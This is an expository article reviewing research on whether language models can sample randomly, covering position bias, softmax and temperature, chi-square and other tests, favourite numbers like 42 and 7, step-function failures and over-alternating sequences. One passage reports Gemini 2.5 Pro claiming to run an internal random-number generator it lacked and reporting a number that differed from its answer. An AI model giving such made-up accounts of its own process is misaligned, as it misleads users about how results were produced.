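# Whether language models can make random choices reliably, or whether external code should make them

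## What a random choice by a language model involves

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on these models, and their users often want something chosen at random: a number, a coin flip, a raffle winner, the order of a list. The model can generate the result itself, or ordinary software around the model can supply it. Results that the model generates itself tend to be uneven and easy to guess. Developers have several remedies, which differ mainly in how much of the choice they leave to the model.

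When an assistant compares four pairs of headphones for a shopper, or four job candidates for an employer, the options appear in some order both in the prompt the model reads and in the answer the person reads. *Position bias* is a tendency to favour an option because of where it stands in a list. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had GPT-4o recommend one of two similar products nearly 15,000 times. It chose the first-listed product in 56.3% of trials, and in about 65% of trials with weak marketing claims. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a stronger position bias in humans than in AI agents when both chose from a list with 48 positions.

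The favoured position varies, though. In the hotel audit *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), most models showed almost no preference for position, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 percentage points. When *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) matched products on price or rating, 13 of 17 models were sensitive to order, and they typically favoured the option they viewed second.

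So a developer can't correct the comparison by subtracting a few points from the first item's score. Shuffling works even if nobody knows which position helps, because each product is equally likely to land there, but it doesn't improve the quality of the comparison. In trials by Buecheler and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first product about 97% of the time. If the two products were shuffled, each would win about half the time, but the random order would determine the winner.

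### Uniform, independent, unpredictable

A *draw* is one act of choosing at random from a set of outcomes with stated probabilities. A *uniform* draw gives every outcome the same probability: 1/2 for each face of a coin, 1/24 for each of the 24 possible orders of four products. *Independent* draws are draws in which earlier results tell an observer nothing about later ones. NIST's *Random Binary Sequence*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks for both and adds that each bit must be unpredictable. The entry treats unpredictability as another way of stating independence. The two come apart as soon as someone has information beyond the earlier results, and a few coins show how:

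- Heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on for ever. The counts balance perfectly, but each flip gives away the next.
- A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The flips are independent and far from uniform, and anyone who bets on heads wins nine times in ten.
- One fair flip, copied onto a hundred lines. Each line taken alone is heads with probability 1/2, and after the first line there is nothing left to find out.
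- A printed table of genuinely fair flips. It is uniform and independent, and useless against an opponent who owns the same table.

The product list can have the same problem as the first coin. If an assistant rotates the order through ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, each product comes first a quarter of the time, which is enough to balance an experiment. But a seller who sees one list can predict the next, and B comes right after A in three of the four lists.

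*Entropy* measures unpredictability in bits. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and the bent coin has 0.47. Rotating the four products from a random starting point gives 2 bits, while shuffling them uniformly gives 4.58.

### How a model emits a token

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy customer-support agent to show how a model produces one token. The agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action.

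First the network turns the text so far into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. In the toy case the scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. A formula called softmax then converts the scores z into *token probabilities*, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

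When T is 1, the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The process so far is deterministic, so the same input under the same numerical conditions gives the same probabilities.

Next, ordinary sampling code outside the network performs the random step. It lays the probabilities end to end along the line from 0 to 1, so that the first token covers 0 to 0.637, the second covers 0.637 to 0.839, and so on. It then gets a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose range contains that number. A value of 0.70 would select the second token and escalate the case. The code appends the token to the text, and the cycle repeats.

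T is the *temperature*, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before the code picks a token. The figures below for the toy agent come from Hydari and Iqbal, and the entropy is calculated from them.

| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 1.39 |
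| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.78 |

The random number usually comes from a *pseudorandom number generator* (PRNG), an algorithm that turns a starting value, the *seed*, into a long sequence that passes statistical tests of randomness. The same seed gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that loads two copies of the small model GPT-2 and gives both the same seed, which should make them produce identical text. Output from commercial services is harder to reproduce, because a server may process a request together with other users' requests, and different groupings can slightly change the model's scores. If an opponent might try to predict the next number, the generator has to be *cryptographically secure*, meaning that nobody can feasibly predict its next output from its earlier ones.

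The sampler and PRNG do not make a coin flip fair, because they select from the probabilities the network assigns. If a user asks for a coin flip and the model assigns 90% to "heads" and 10% to "tails", a sampler that works correctly will return heads about nine times in ten. Replacing the PRNG with a source of true randomness, such as a device that measures radioactive decay, would not change that proportion. The network learns its probabilities in training, first on large text collections and then in *post-training*, which turns the resulting base model into an assistant. Neither stage necessarily trains a model to put 50% on each face.

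Raising the temperature reduces a model's bias between two options but doesn't remove it. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) writes the adjustment as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. For the 90/10 coin, a temperature of 2 gives 75/25, and a temperature of 10 still gives about 55/45. The coin becomes fair only as the temperature approaches infinity, and long before then every irrelevant token in the vocabulary has also become more likely. At a temperature of zero, the code conventionally takes the most probable token every time, so even a model with a 51/49 split in favor of heads would always answer heads.

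### What the task asks for and what comes out

*D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three distributions: the one the task requires, the token probabilities at each step, and the distribution of finished answers. For a one-word coin flip in a *stateless call*, a request that carries no memory of earlier requests, the distribution of answers nearly matches the token probabilities. A thousand such calls behave like the bent coin above, with flips that are independent but biased according to the token probabilities.

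In *batch generation*, where a user asks for many draws in one response, the draws can roughly follow the requested distribution even when most of them are predictable from the token probabilities. Gu, Pang and colleagues asked models for hundreds of digits that followed a stated distribution. The finished lists roughly matched it, but at each step Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave a single digit most of the probability, usually more than 90% on average.

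When answers take several tokens, an even choice among them may require uneven probabilities at the first token. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, point out that "move left" and "move right" share a first token. Suppose a game agent must choose evenly among "move left", "move right", "fire" and "wait". If the model spreads its first token evenly over "move", "fire" and "wait", and then splits left and right evenly, each move gets 1/6 and the other two actions get 1/3 each. An even choice requires 1/2 on "move". In general, the probability of a wording is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, and the probability of an answer is the sum over every wording that counts as that answer.

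Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and the sampler picks every token of that trace too. If the trace ends with a decision for heads, the final token "heads" has a probability close to 1. Across many runs, 60% of traces might decide on heads and 40% on tails, but the final token would have a probability close to 1 each time. Because of this, Gu, De and colleagues switched reasoning off when they measured token probabilities directly, and relied on counts of actual answers for their main results. Counting answers is generally safer, though it takes many calls.

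### Measuring a skew

Suppose 100 requested coin flips come back as 60 heads and 40 tails. The *chi-square test* compares each count with the count a fair coin would give on average, squares the gap, divides by the expected count and adds up:

(60 − 50)²/50 + (40 − 50)²/50 = 2 + 2 = 4

For two outcomes, a fair coin produces a chi-square statistic of 4 or more about 4.6% of the time. That figure is the *p-value*. Researchers commonly set the cutoff at 5%, so a coin with a statistic of 4 just fails the test. The chi-square p-value is an approximation, though, and an exact calculation for 100 fair flips gives 5.7%, which passes. With 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the statistic rises to 40 and the coin clearly fails.

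The p-value therefore mixes the size of a bias with the amount of data. *Total variation distance* measures size alone. It is half the summed absolute differences between two probability distributions, 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For the 60/40 coin:

½ × (|0.60 − 0.50| + |0.40 − 0.50|) = 0.10

The distance from an even split is 0.10 for both 60 in 100 and 600 in 1,000. This measure is less reliable for small samples, because 100 flips of a fair coin will differ from an even split by about 0.04 on average, just by chance.

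Papers define the distance differently, so readers need to convert their figures before comparing them. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, describe it as the sum of the differences without halving it, which would turn 0.10 into 0.20. Gu, Pang and colleagues divide the sum by the number of outcomes. For a nearly flat target over nine digits, they report a distance from the target of 0.011 for DeepSeek-V3's finished lists and 0.182 for its step-by-step token probabilities. Using half the sum, those figures become 0.05 and 0.82, so the finished lists nearly matched the target even though the model was almost certain of its next digit at nearly every step.

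Chi-square needs outcomes that fall into separate bins. For a number anywhere between 0 and 1, or a draw from a bell curve, the usual choice is the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*. It plots the share of results at or below each value alongside the share the target distribution would give, and measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. With 100 draws and a uniform target between 0 and 1, a gap above roughly 0.136 fails at the 5% level, so a model that never returns anything under 0.3 fails because its gap is at least 0.3. Gu, De and colleagues use chi-square for their discrete targets and Kolmogorov-Smirnov for the continuous ones. They treat a p-value above 0.05 as insufficient evidence of a mismatch, not as evidence of a good match.

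All three measures ignore order. Heads-tails repeated fifty times scores a perfect 0 on both chi-square and total variation distance. A *runs test* detects the pattern by counting unbroken stretches of the same face. This sequence has 100 stretches, while a fair sequence with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 51. For this reason, the NIST manual *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010) lists tests for runs and serial patterns separately from the plain count of zeros and ones. Course slides from Georgia Tech quote the manual's warning that no set of tests can absolutely certify a generator for a particular use, and the printed table of fair flips would pass all of these tests.

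### Where the draw can happen

In *in-model randomization*, the user or developer asks the model to list the four headphones in random order, and the model writes out an order itself. The sampler still selects each token, but it only applies the probabilities it receives from the model.

The model can instead call a tool. It writes a line of Python to shuffle a list, or a request to a random-number service, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The random-number generator makes the random choice, but the model still has to decide to call the tool, call it correctly and report the result.

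The remaining places are in the *system layer*, the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and displays its answers. When code in that layer makes the draw instead of the model, this is called *external randomization*. A tool call is one form of it. The application can also make the draw before the model runs, by shuffling the headphones before it builds the prompt. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes recommender systems that query the model several times about the same candidates, in a new random order each time. In a variant called *seed injection*, code supplies all the randomness by placing a random value in the prompt, and the model uses arithmetic to turn that value into a choice. For example, given 0.6394 and four products, the model multiplies the two numbers to get 2.56, rounds down to 2 and, counting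 from zero, picks the third product.

The application can instead make the random draw after the model runs. The model assesses the four products in whatever order it received them, and code shuffles the finished assessments before the shopper sees them. This protects only against the shopper's position bias. If the model wrote a more favorable assessment of a pair of headphones because it came first in the prompt, shuffling the assessments doesn't correct that.

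## Numbers and coin flips requested one at a time

When each draw is a separate stateless call, earlier answers can't influence later ones, so a thousand repetitions of one request show the distribution the model draws from. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin found in 2023 that models asked for random numbers gave uneven results. *FLIPS* (2026) describes a 2024 test by Harrison in which ChatGPT-3.5 did better than humans but was less even than a pseudorandom number generator. Ansari's *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that in 2025 Coronado-Blázquez made 75,600 calls to six models in seven languages, and that the favourite numbers between 1 and 100 were 37, 47 and 73.

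### Favourite numbers

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) made 200 calls for each of several plain requests, with no story or task around them, and one answer dominated the responses to each request.

| Request | Most common answer | Share of answers | Share in a fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
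| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 3.8% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% |

When the prompt added "Do not pick 42", the model gave 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families also each had a number between 1 and 100 that they gave most often: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Banning the most common answer therefore makes another number the most common, and switching models may change it again.

Two hundred answers are enough to find a model's favourite number but too few to estimate how often rare numbers come up. Ansari avoided sampling by calculating the probabilities directly, which is possible for models whose internals are public. For each integer, he multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model stops there. Without the stopping probability, the figure for "1" would include the probability of "17" in models that write both with the same first token. As a check,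 he drew 5,000 answers from one small model. Its favourite number made up 58.7% of the valid answers, compared with 57.9% in the calculation.

Across 33 test conditions with post-trained models, 7 was the most probable number between 1 and 10 in 28 of them. Between 1 and 100, 42 was the most frequent favourite, but most conditions had some other one. The models agreed better on what to avoid. Multiples of 10 got at most 12% of their fair share, and the models almost never returned the lowest or highest number in the range. In the most extreme case, Gemma-3-4b had to choose between 1 and 30 after the opening "Answer: ", and the probability of 17 was 1.000 to three decimals. (The same model before post-training was far more even.)

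People also favor 7, but much less strongly. Ansari cites pooled surveys in which 1,770 people named a digit between 0 and 9, and 28.4% of them chose 7.

### Larger tests

Gu, De and colleagues gave models more formal instructions, such as to sample a value from a uniform distribution on a given set, and repeated them 1,024 times for each distribution. They report results for two Qwen3 models and two Gemini models on three targets: the digits 0 to 9, numbers between 0 and 1, and a standard bell curve. All twelve combinations failed, with p-values below 10⁻²³⁰ for the digits and a highest p-value overall of about 2 × 10⁻⁴², for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the bell curve. The larger Qwen model and the newer Gemini model failed as clearly as the others.

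The token probabilities show how large the skew is, which the p-values don't. With reasoning switched off, OLMo-3-7B-Think put 69.4% of the probability on the digit 3, 15.5% on 7, and less than 0.1% each on 1 and 6. Its total variation distance from an even split is 0.65, compared with 0.9 for a model that always gives the same digit.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested more models on more distributions. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, for one number per call, making 1,000 stateless calls for each model on each of 15 distributions. These ranged from a coin with a 70% chance of landing on 1 to distributions unfamiliar to most people outside statistics. A model passed on a distribution if its answers gave a p-value above 0.01. The paper used a chi-square test for whole-number outcomes and a version of the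 Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for continuous ones. The latter compared the model's 1,000 numbers with 1,000 from ordinary statistical software.

Llama 4 Scout passed the test for one distribution, the 70% coin, and the other ten models passed none. A correct sampler would fail only 1% of tests at this threshold, so it would be expected to pass about 163 of the 165 tests across all models. The total number of passes was still one at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.005.

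A pass/fail test doesn't show how far a model missed the target, so Zhao and colleagues also report the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how far the answers would have to move, on average, to match the target. For a number between 0 and 1, eight of the 11 models scored between 0.15 and 0.20. A program that always returned 0.5 would score 0.25, and a random-number generator would score around 0.01 over 1,000 draws, so these eight models scored closer to the constant than to the generator.

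Zhao and colleagues conclude that current models lack "a functional internal sampler", while conceding that this doesn't rule one out for future models.

### Changing the settings

The sampling code that makes the final pick has adjustable settings. Besides temperature, most services offer *top-p*, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total such as 95%, and *top-k*, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Both can only remove candidates, so neither can improve a less probable number's chances relative to the most probable one.

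Gu, De and colleagues started from the settings recommended for Qwen3 (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20) and varied one setting at a time. They tried temperatures from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1, and top-k from 10 to no limit. The p-values for the uniform targets stayed close to zero throughout. The highest p-value for the bell curve was 7 × 10⁻⁸, at a temperature of 1.8. When they raised the temperature as far as 10, the models still failed and began to put their answers in the wrong format and return enormous numbers.

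OLMo's probabilities show why a moderate increase in temperature does so little. At a temperature of 1, the digit 3 is about 3,500 times as likely as the digit 1. A temperature of 2 reduces that ratio to its square root, so 3 is still about 59 times as likely. If a model reasons first and that reasoning determines the answer, temperature mostly affects how the reasoning is worded.

Zhao and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-4o and Gemma 3 with four temperatures and three values of top-p. Of 180 combinations of model, setting and distribution, one passed: GPT-4o at a temperature of 1.2 on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very long tails. With so many combinations tried, a single pass is weak evidence for using a temperature of 1.2.

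Ansari's calculated probabilities for integers from 1 to 30 were already skewed before the sampling code received them. Setting top-p to 0.95 in that code typically added 0.035 to the total variation distance.

Reasoning can make the problem less severe, but it doesn't fix it either. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B returned 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100. Turning reasoning on made its answers vary, but they still failed the tests. Gu, De and colleagues couldn't run the comparison on Gemini 2.5 Pro or 3.0 Pro because neither lets users switch reasoning off.

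### A request for 45% that gives 2%

Most of the requests so far were for uniform draws, but Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked for uneven ones. Their prompt told the model to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, and they made 100 separate calls for each value of p. When p was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of the 100 calls.

The share of "1" answers stayed near zero until p reached 50%, then jumped to nearly 100%, forming a *step function*. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the highest its service allows, made practically no difference. All seven other models Yang and Zhang tested produced the same step.

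Unlike a favourite number such as 42, the answer "0" changes as soon as the requested probability crosses 50%. Yang and Zhang used pairs of words to separate the model's preference for one answer from the effect of the requested probability. When each word was supposed to have a 50% chance, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time. When they lowered the requested probability of "sun" to 49%, the model never chose it. The model therefore uses the stated probability to find the likelier answer, and then gives that answer nearly every time.

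When a model is asked to choose among equally likely options, the stated probabilities give it no reason to pick one over another, so its preferences for particular words, numbers or positions determine the choice. This applies when an assistant is asked to put one of four pairs of headphones first, with equal chances. If the request instead gave one pair a 26% chance and each of the others slightly less, a model that always picks the likeliest option would put that pair first every time.

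The size of the error depends on how close the options' probabilities are. With two options, a model that always picks the more likely one misses the target by the probability of the other, which is 0.45 for a 45/55 split and only 0.02 for a 2/98 split. Even an error of 0.02 can mean complete failure. If a shop told such a model to flag 2% of orders at random for inspection, the model would flag none.

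Zhao and colleagues' 70% coin fits the same pattern. For an outcome that can only be 0 or 1, the Wasserstein distance is just the gap between the actual and intended share of 1s. A model that always answered 1 would score about 0.30, and six of the 11 models scored 0.31 or 0.32. (The small excess probably comes from chance variation in the comparison sample.)

The rule that models return the most likely option describes choices between two options very well, but choices among three only roughly. Yang and Zhang fixed the probability of "1" at 40%, varied the probability of "2", and assigned the remainder to "0". When "0" had a 60% chance, all five models tested returned it nearly every time. When it had a 50% chance, still the highest of the three, the share of "0" answers ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model.

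Always naming the likelier side would be the right policy if the task were to guess how a coin will land. With a 45/55 coin, that policy would be correct 55% of the time, while mixing the answers 45/55 would be correct 50.5% of the time. Yang and Zhang suspect that training on benchmark questions with a single correct answer pushes models toward this habit. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

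### Stating the right probabilities and not following them

Yang and Zhang's gene-mapping task makes it hard to defend the models by saying that they misunderstand the request. Laboratories measure a gene's activity by reading many short fragments of genetic material and counting how many match the gene. Some fragments match two similar genes equally well. Yang and Zhang described one such fragment to the model, told it that 1,000 other fragments had matched gene A and 1,500 had matched gene B, and asked it to assign the fragment to A or B so that the final counts would reflect the genes' true activity.

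The sensible policy is to choose A 40% of the time. All five models worked out that figure in their reasoning without being told it, but then chose A in close to 0% of calls. When Yang and Zhang changed the counts so that the models should choose A more than half the time, they almost always chose it.

In a real analysis, the mistake would accumulate. If 500 fragments were ambiguous in this way, splitting them 40/60 between genes A and B would keep gene A at 40% of the total, while assigning them all to B would reduce A to 33%. Each assignment and its explanation would look reasonable on its own.

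Gu, De and colleagues published summaries of reasoning traces that show the same gap. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly gives each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of 1/10, and then answers 7. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro describes running its "internal pseudo-random number generator" and reports that it produced a 3, but answers 8. The model had no access to a generator in that test, so the description was made up as well as inconsistent with the answer. A user who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt that the number was chosen at random.

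The gap also appears when the random choice is one detail in a piece of writing. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 image descriptions each, all of a person in a coat. The prompt stated the required share of each attribute. GPT-4o made 75% of the people male, against a target of 49.5%, and none of the people Hispanic, against a target of 20%. Llama 4 Scout made 97% of its people female. Llama 3.3 was told to use seven coat colours equally but chose green 96% of the time. Heights were supposed to have a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the models' ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm.

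Asking for one attribute at a time hardly helped, with one pass in 20 tests. In some of the failures, the answers varied but in the wrong proportions. For example, GPT-4o described 42% of its people as White and 34% as Asian, when the targets were 57.5% and 6.5%.

### Changing the language

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven multimodal models to flip a coin in four languages, with 50 calls in each language and reasoning switched off. The table gives the share of flips that gave the more common face, which would be a little over 50% for a fair coin.

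| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% | 54% | 72% |

The favoured face can change as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost nothing but tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, and mostly heads in French. (The paper's text places Claude's perfect 100% in Chinese, while its table places it in English.)

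With only 50 flips per combination, even a fair coin can give an uneven split by chance. An exact test at the 5% level accepts splits up to 64/36. Seven of the 28 combinations fall within that range and are therefore compatible with a fair coin, compared with about 27 expected from 28 fair coins. No model passes in all four languages, and Claude and Doubao pass in none.

GPT 5.1's coin flips looked fair when it was prompted in Chinese, but in Spanish it gave one face 98% of the time. Fifty fair-looking flips from one prompt therefore don't show that the model will be fair with another. A correction tuned to one language would also be wrong in another, and the same could be true of any other change in the wording.

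### A wider range of answers

Zheng and colleagues also asked for integers from −10 to 10 and for four-digit PINs. They divided the entropy of the answers by the highest entropy possible, so a score of 0 means the same answer every time and 1 means a perfectly even spread. On the integers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0 in both English and Chinese, while Kimi K2.5 scored 0.73 in English and 0 in Chinese. The best scores were around 0.87. A fair draw would score about 0.93, because 50 random answers won't spread evenly over 21 numbers.

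The PINs seem to be the exception to the general failure. Most of the models scored above 0.87, and Qwen 3.6 Plus reached 0.99 in both languages, which Zheng and colleagues call near-perfect uniformity. Claude again repeated itself and scored under 0.27.

The high scores establish less than that. There are 10,000 possible PINs, and each model produced 50. Even if all 50 were different, their entropy would be only 42% of the maximum for 10,000 outcomes, so the paper's formula can't give a score of 0.99. The scores make sense if the calculation used the maximum for 50 outcomes instead, in which case Qwen's 0.99 means that nearly all of its PINs were different from one another.

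That is a real difference from Claude, but it is far from evidence that these models choose uniformly. A program that drew from only 1,000 of the 10,000 PINs would repeat itself about once in 50 draws and would also score around 0.99, as would a model that avoided every PIN starting with 0. The result shows that some models stop repeating themselves when the range is large. Testing whether every PIN is equally likely would take far more than 50 calls.

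### The newest models

The models in these studies date mostly from 2025 and early 2026, and models have changed quickly since. On 1 September 2026, *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) requested lottery tickets, six numbers out of 49, from systems including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5. It called each system 200 separate times at default settings. The tickets were again concentrated. There are almost 14 million possible tickets, so 200 tickets drawn at random would include a repeat in only about one of every 700 experiments.

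*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, November 2026) reports the most recent test, which covered Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, plus three models that Foster ran on his own hardware. The prompt named two letters and told the model to choose one with a stated probability. Foster used nine probabilities between 1% and 99%, and varied the letters and their order. Each of the three commercial models gave 120 answers per probability, enough to detect an error of about nine percentage points when the stated probability is near 50%.

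In Foster's tests, none of the six models reliably followed the stated probabilities without a random-number tool, even though the commercial ones reasoned before answering. Showing the models a record of their previous choices didn't solve the problem. Foster writes that his results agree with earlier findings that models return the most likely option when asked to sample, so the pattern Yang and Zhang found in 2025 persists in newer models.

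Foster's work also shows how a test can make a model look random when it isn't. In a separate game whose payoffs gave no reason to prefer either of two actions, the three commercial models picked the action listed first in the prompt in at least 348 of 360 replies. They still chose each action about half the time, because Foster had listed each one first in half of the prompts.

No preprint appears to have tested single draws from the flagship models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Earlier results give no reason to expect a stronger model to do better by default. Among the seven models Zheng and colleagues tested, the ones the public rated higher tended to give less varied answers, though seven models are too few to establish a trend, and switching reasoning off may have affected some more than others.

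## Sequences and orderings

When every draw is a separate stateless call, each one starts from the same token probabilities. The probabilities for each draw depend on earlier draws if the model can read them, either because it is writing a batch in one response or because software pastes its previous answers into the next prompt. After too many heads, the model can make tails more likely, which improves the overall proportions but also helps an observer guess the next flip.

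Models can balance their answers within a response even when they give only two. Yang and Zhang asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for two answers in one response, each to be "1" with a stated probability. At 49%, the first answer was "0" nearly every time, as in single calls, and the second was "1" nearly every time. About half of the answers were therefore "1", which is as close to 49% as a pair can get, but anyone who knew the pattern could have predicted both. Just above 50%, the first answer was usually "1" and the second "0". Four other models compensated in the same way.

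### Twenty coin flips

Psychologists have asked people to make up random sequences for over a century, so there is plenty of human data for comparison. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) gave models the same task, using the prompts "Flip 20 coins" and "Flip 20 fair coins" at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. They took the human figures from older published studies. The main tests in the current version of the paper cover six models, all from 2024 or earlier: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

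| | Fair coin | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences that start with heads | 50% | about 80% | over 94% |
| Flips that differ from the one before | 50% | about 60% | about 70% in most models |
| Error when predicting the next flip | 0.25 | just above 0.24 | lower in most models |

When people make up coin flips, they switch between heads and tails too often because a long run doesn't look random to them. Most of the models switched even more often. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4 often strictly alternated heads and tails. In a separate measurement, it gave heads a probability of 0.1% after one head and 99.6% after one tail. Van Koevering and Kleinberg report that all the models almost completely avoided three heads in a row, which appears in about 79% of fair 20-flip sequences.

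For the last row of the table, they fitted a simple statistical model that predicts each flip from the seven before it. The error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. No forecast can average below 0.25 on a fair coin. Llama 3 scored 0.149, which makes its flips about as predictable as those of a coin that lands the same way 82% of the time. It also began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, which a fair coin does one time in 16. Llama 3.1 did much better, with an error of 0.248.

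GPT-3.5 was another partial exception, with some long runs and less predictable flips at high temperatures. This evidence is weak, though, because 40% to 81% of its replies, depending on the temperature, contained no usable sequence.

The tendency to switch appeared in all eight versions of the task, including random walks and strings of bits, not just with coins. It was strongest when the prompt asked the model to assign 20 patients at random to treatment or control, where Llama 3.1 switched groups 80% of the time. A doctor who knew the last assignment could usually guess the next one, and could delay enrolling a patient until the preferred group was likely to come next.

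The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 switched faces 65% of the time when the flips had spaces between them. Without spaces, it switched only 38% of the time, which produced too many repeats instead of too few. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found almost no written-out coin-flip sequences in large samples of typical training text, so the models are unlikely to be copying memorized examples. They couldn't establish where the habit comes from.

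### Hundreds of draws at once

Zhao and colleagues also ran their 15-distribution test by asking each of the 11 models for 1,000 draws in one response. The median model passed one of the 15 distributions (7%), and the best, GPT-4o, passed six. Altogether, the models passed 18 of 165 tests, compared with one when each draw was a separate call.

Batches therefore help only a little, and longer ones can make the results worse. Zhao and colleagues varied the batch size for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. As the batches grew, the lists first moved closer to the target distribution and then away from it, with the error rising steadily beyond 1,000 draws, whereas lists from a real random number generator would keep getting closer.

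These tests don't measure order. Gu, De and colleagues examined it directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for digits from 0 to 9, one per call, with all its earlier digits included in each prompt. The counts were reasonably even. They then calculated the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between each draw and the draw a fixed number of steps earlier, which is close to zero at every distance for independent draws. Gemini's was negative at distances of one to ten steps because the model tended to move away from digits it had just given. In the published summaries of its reasoning, the model correctly treats the earlier digits as irrelevant, but its answers avoid them anyway.

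When the prompt contained only the latest digit, the counts became skewed again, and the answers jumped back and forth between 1 or 2 and 7. A full record doesn't always fix the problem either, as Foster's tests showed. Qwen3-32B struggled with the same task even with a full record, and Gemini still missed the target for a bell curve.

Batches of digits produced the clearest failure. Gu, De and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 digits in one response. The model often lost count, and some responses ran to more than 10,000. In one printed response, the first 40 digits look irregular, and then this block begins:

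4, 9, 0, 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5

The model then repeats the block in the same order until the end of the response. Each digit makes up almost exactly a tenth of the list, but an observer who has seen the block twice can predict every later digit, so the rest of the list has no entropy.

Even when a whole batch was balanced, its first and second digits still favoured particular values across repeated batches, just as single draws do. Batches are therefore of limited help to an assistant that lists four pairs of headphones. Each shopper usually starts a new conversation, so the model has no access to the orders it gave other shoppers and can't balance a new one against them.

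### Too even to be random

When answers are drawn at random, the number of times each one appears should vary from run to run. If ten independent answers each have a 15% chance of being "1", exactly one "1" will appear in about 35% of runs, none in 20%, and three or more in 18%. Yang and Zhang asked five models for ten such answers, 1,000 times each, and the number of "1"s varied too little in every model. Four models usually gave exactly one "1", and Qwen 3 gave none in 98.8% of runs.

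A total that varies too little means that the draws depend on each other. For n draws that are each "1" with probability p, the variance of the total is

n·p(1 − p) + n(n − 1)·c

where c is the average covariance between two draws, a measure of how much they move together. Independent draws have a covariance of 0, which leaves the first term. If the total never changes, the whole expression must be 0, so c has to be −p(1 − p)/(n − 1). Dividing by the variance of a single draw gives an average correlation of −1/(n − 1), or −0.11 for ten draws. In other words, each "1" makes the others less likely.

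This helps to interpret a result that otherwise looks like a success for the models. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of how often each of 12 to 54 outcomes had occurred and asked for new samples with the same distribution. They requested seven samples per outcome and measured the total variation distance between the samples and the table. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini came closer to the target than Python's random-number generator. The paper describes sampling as a surprising strength and takes the low distances as a sign that the models' underlying distribution is remarkably close to the target.

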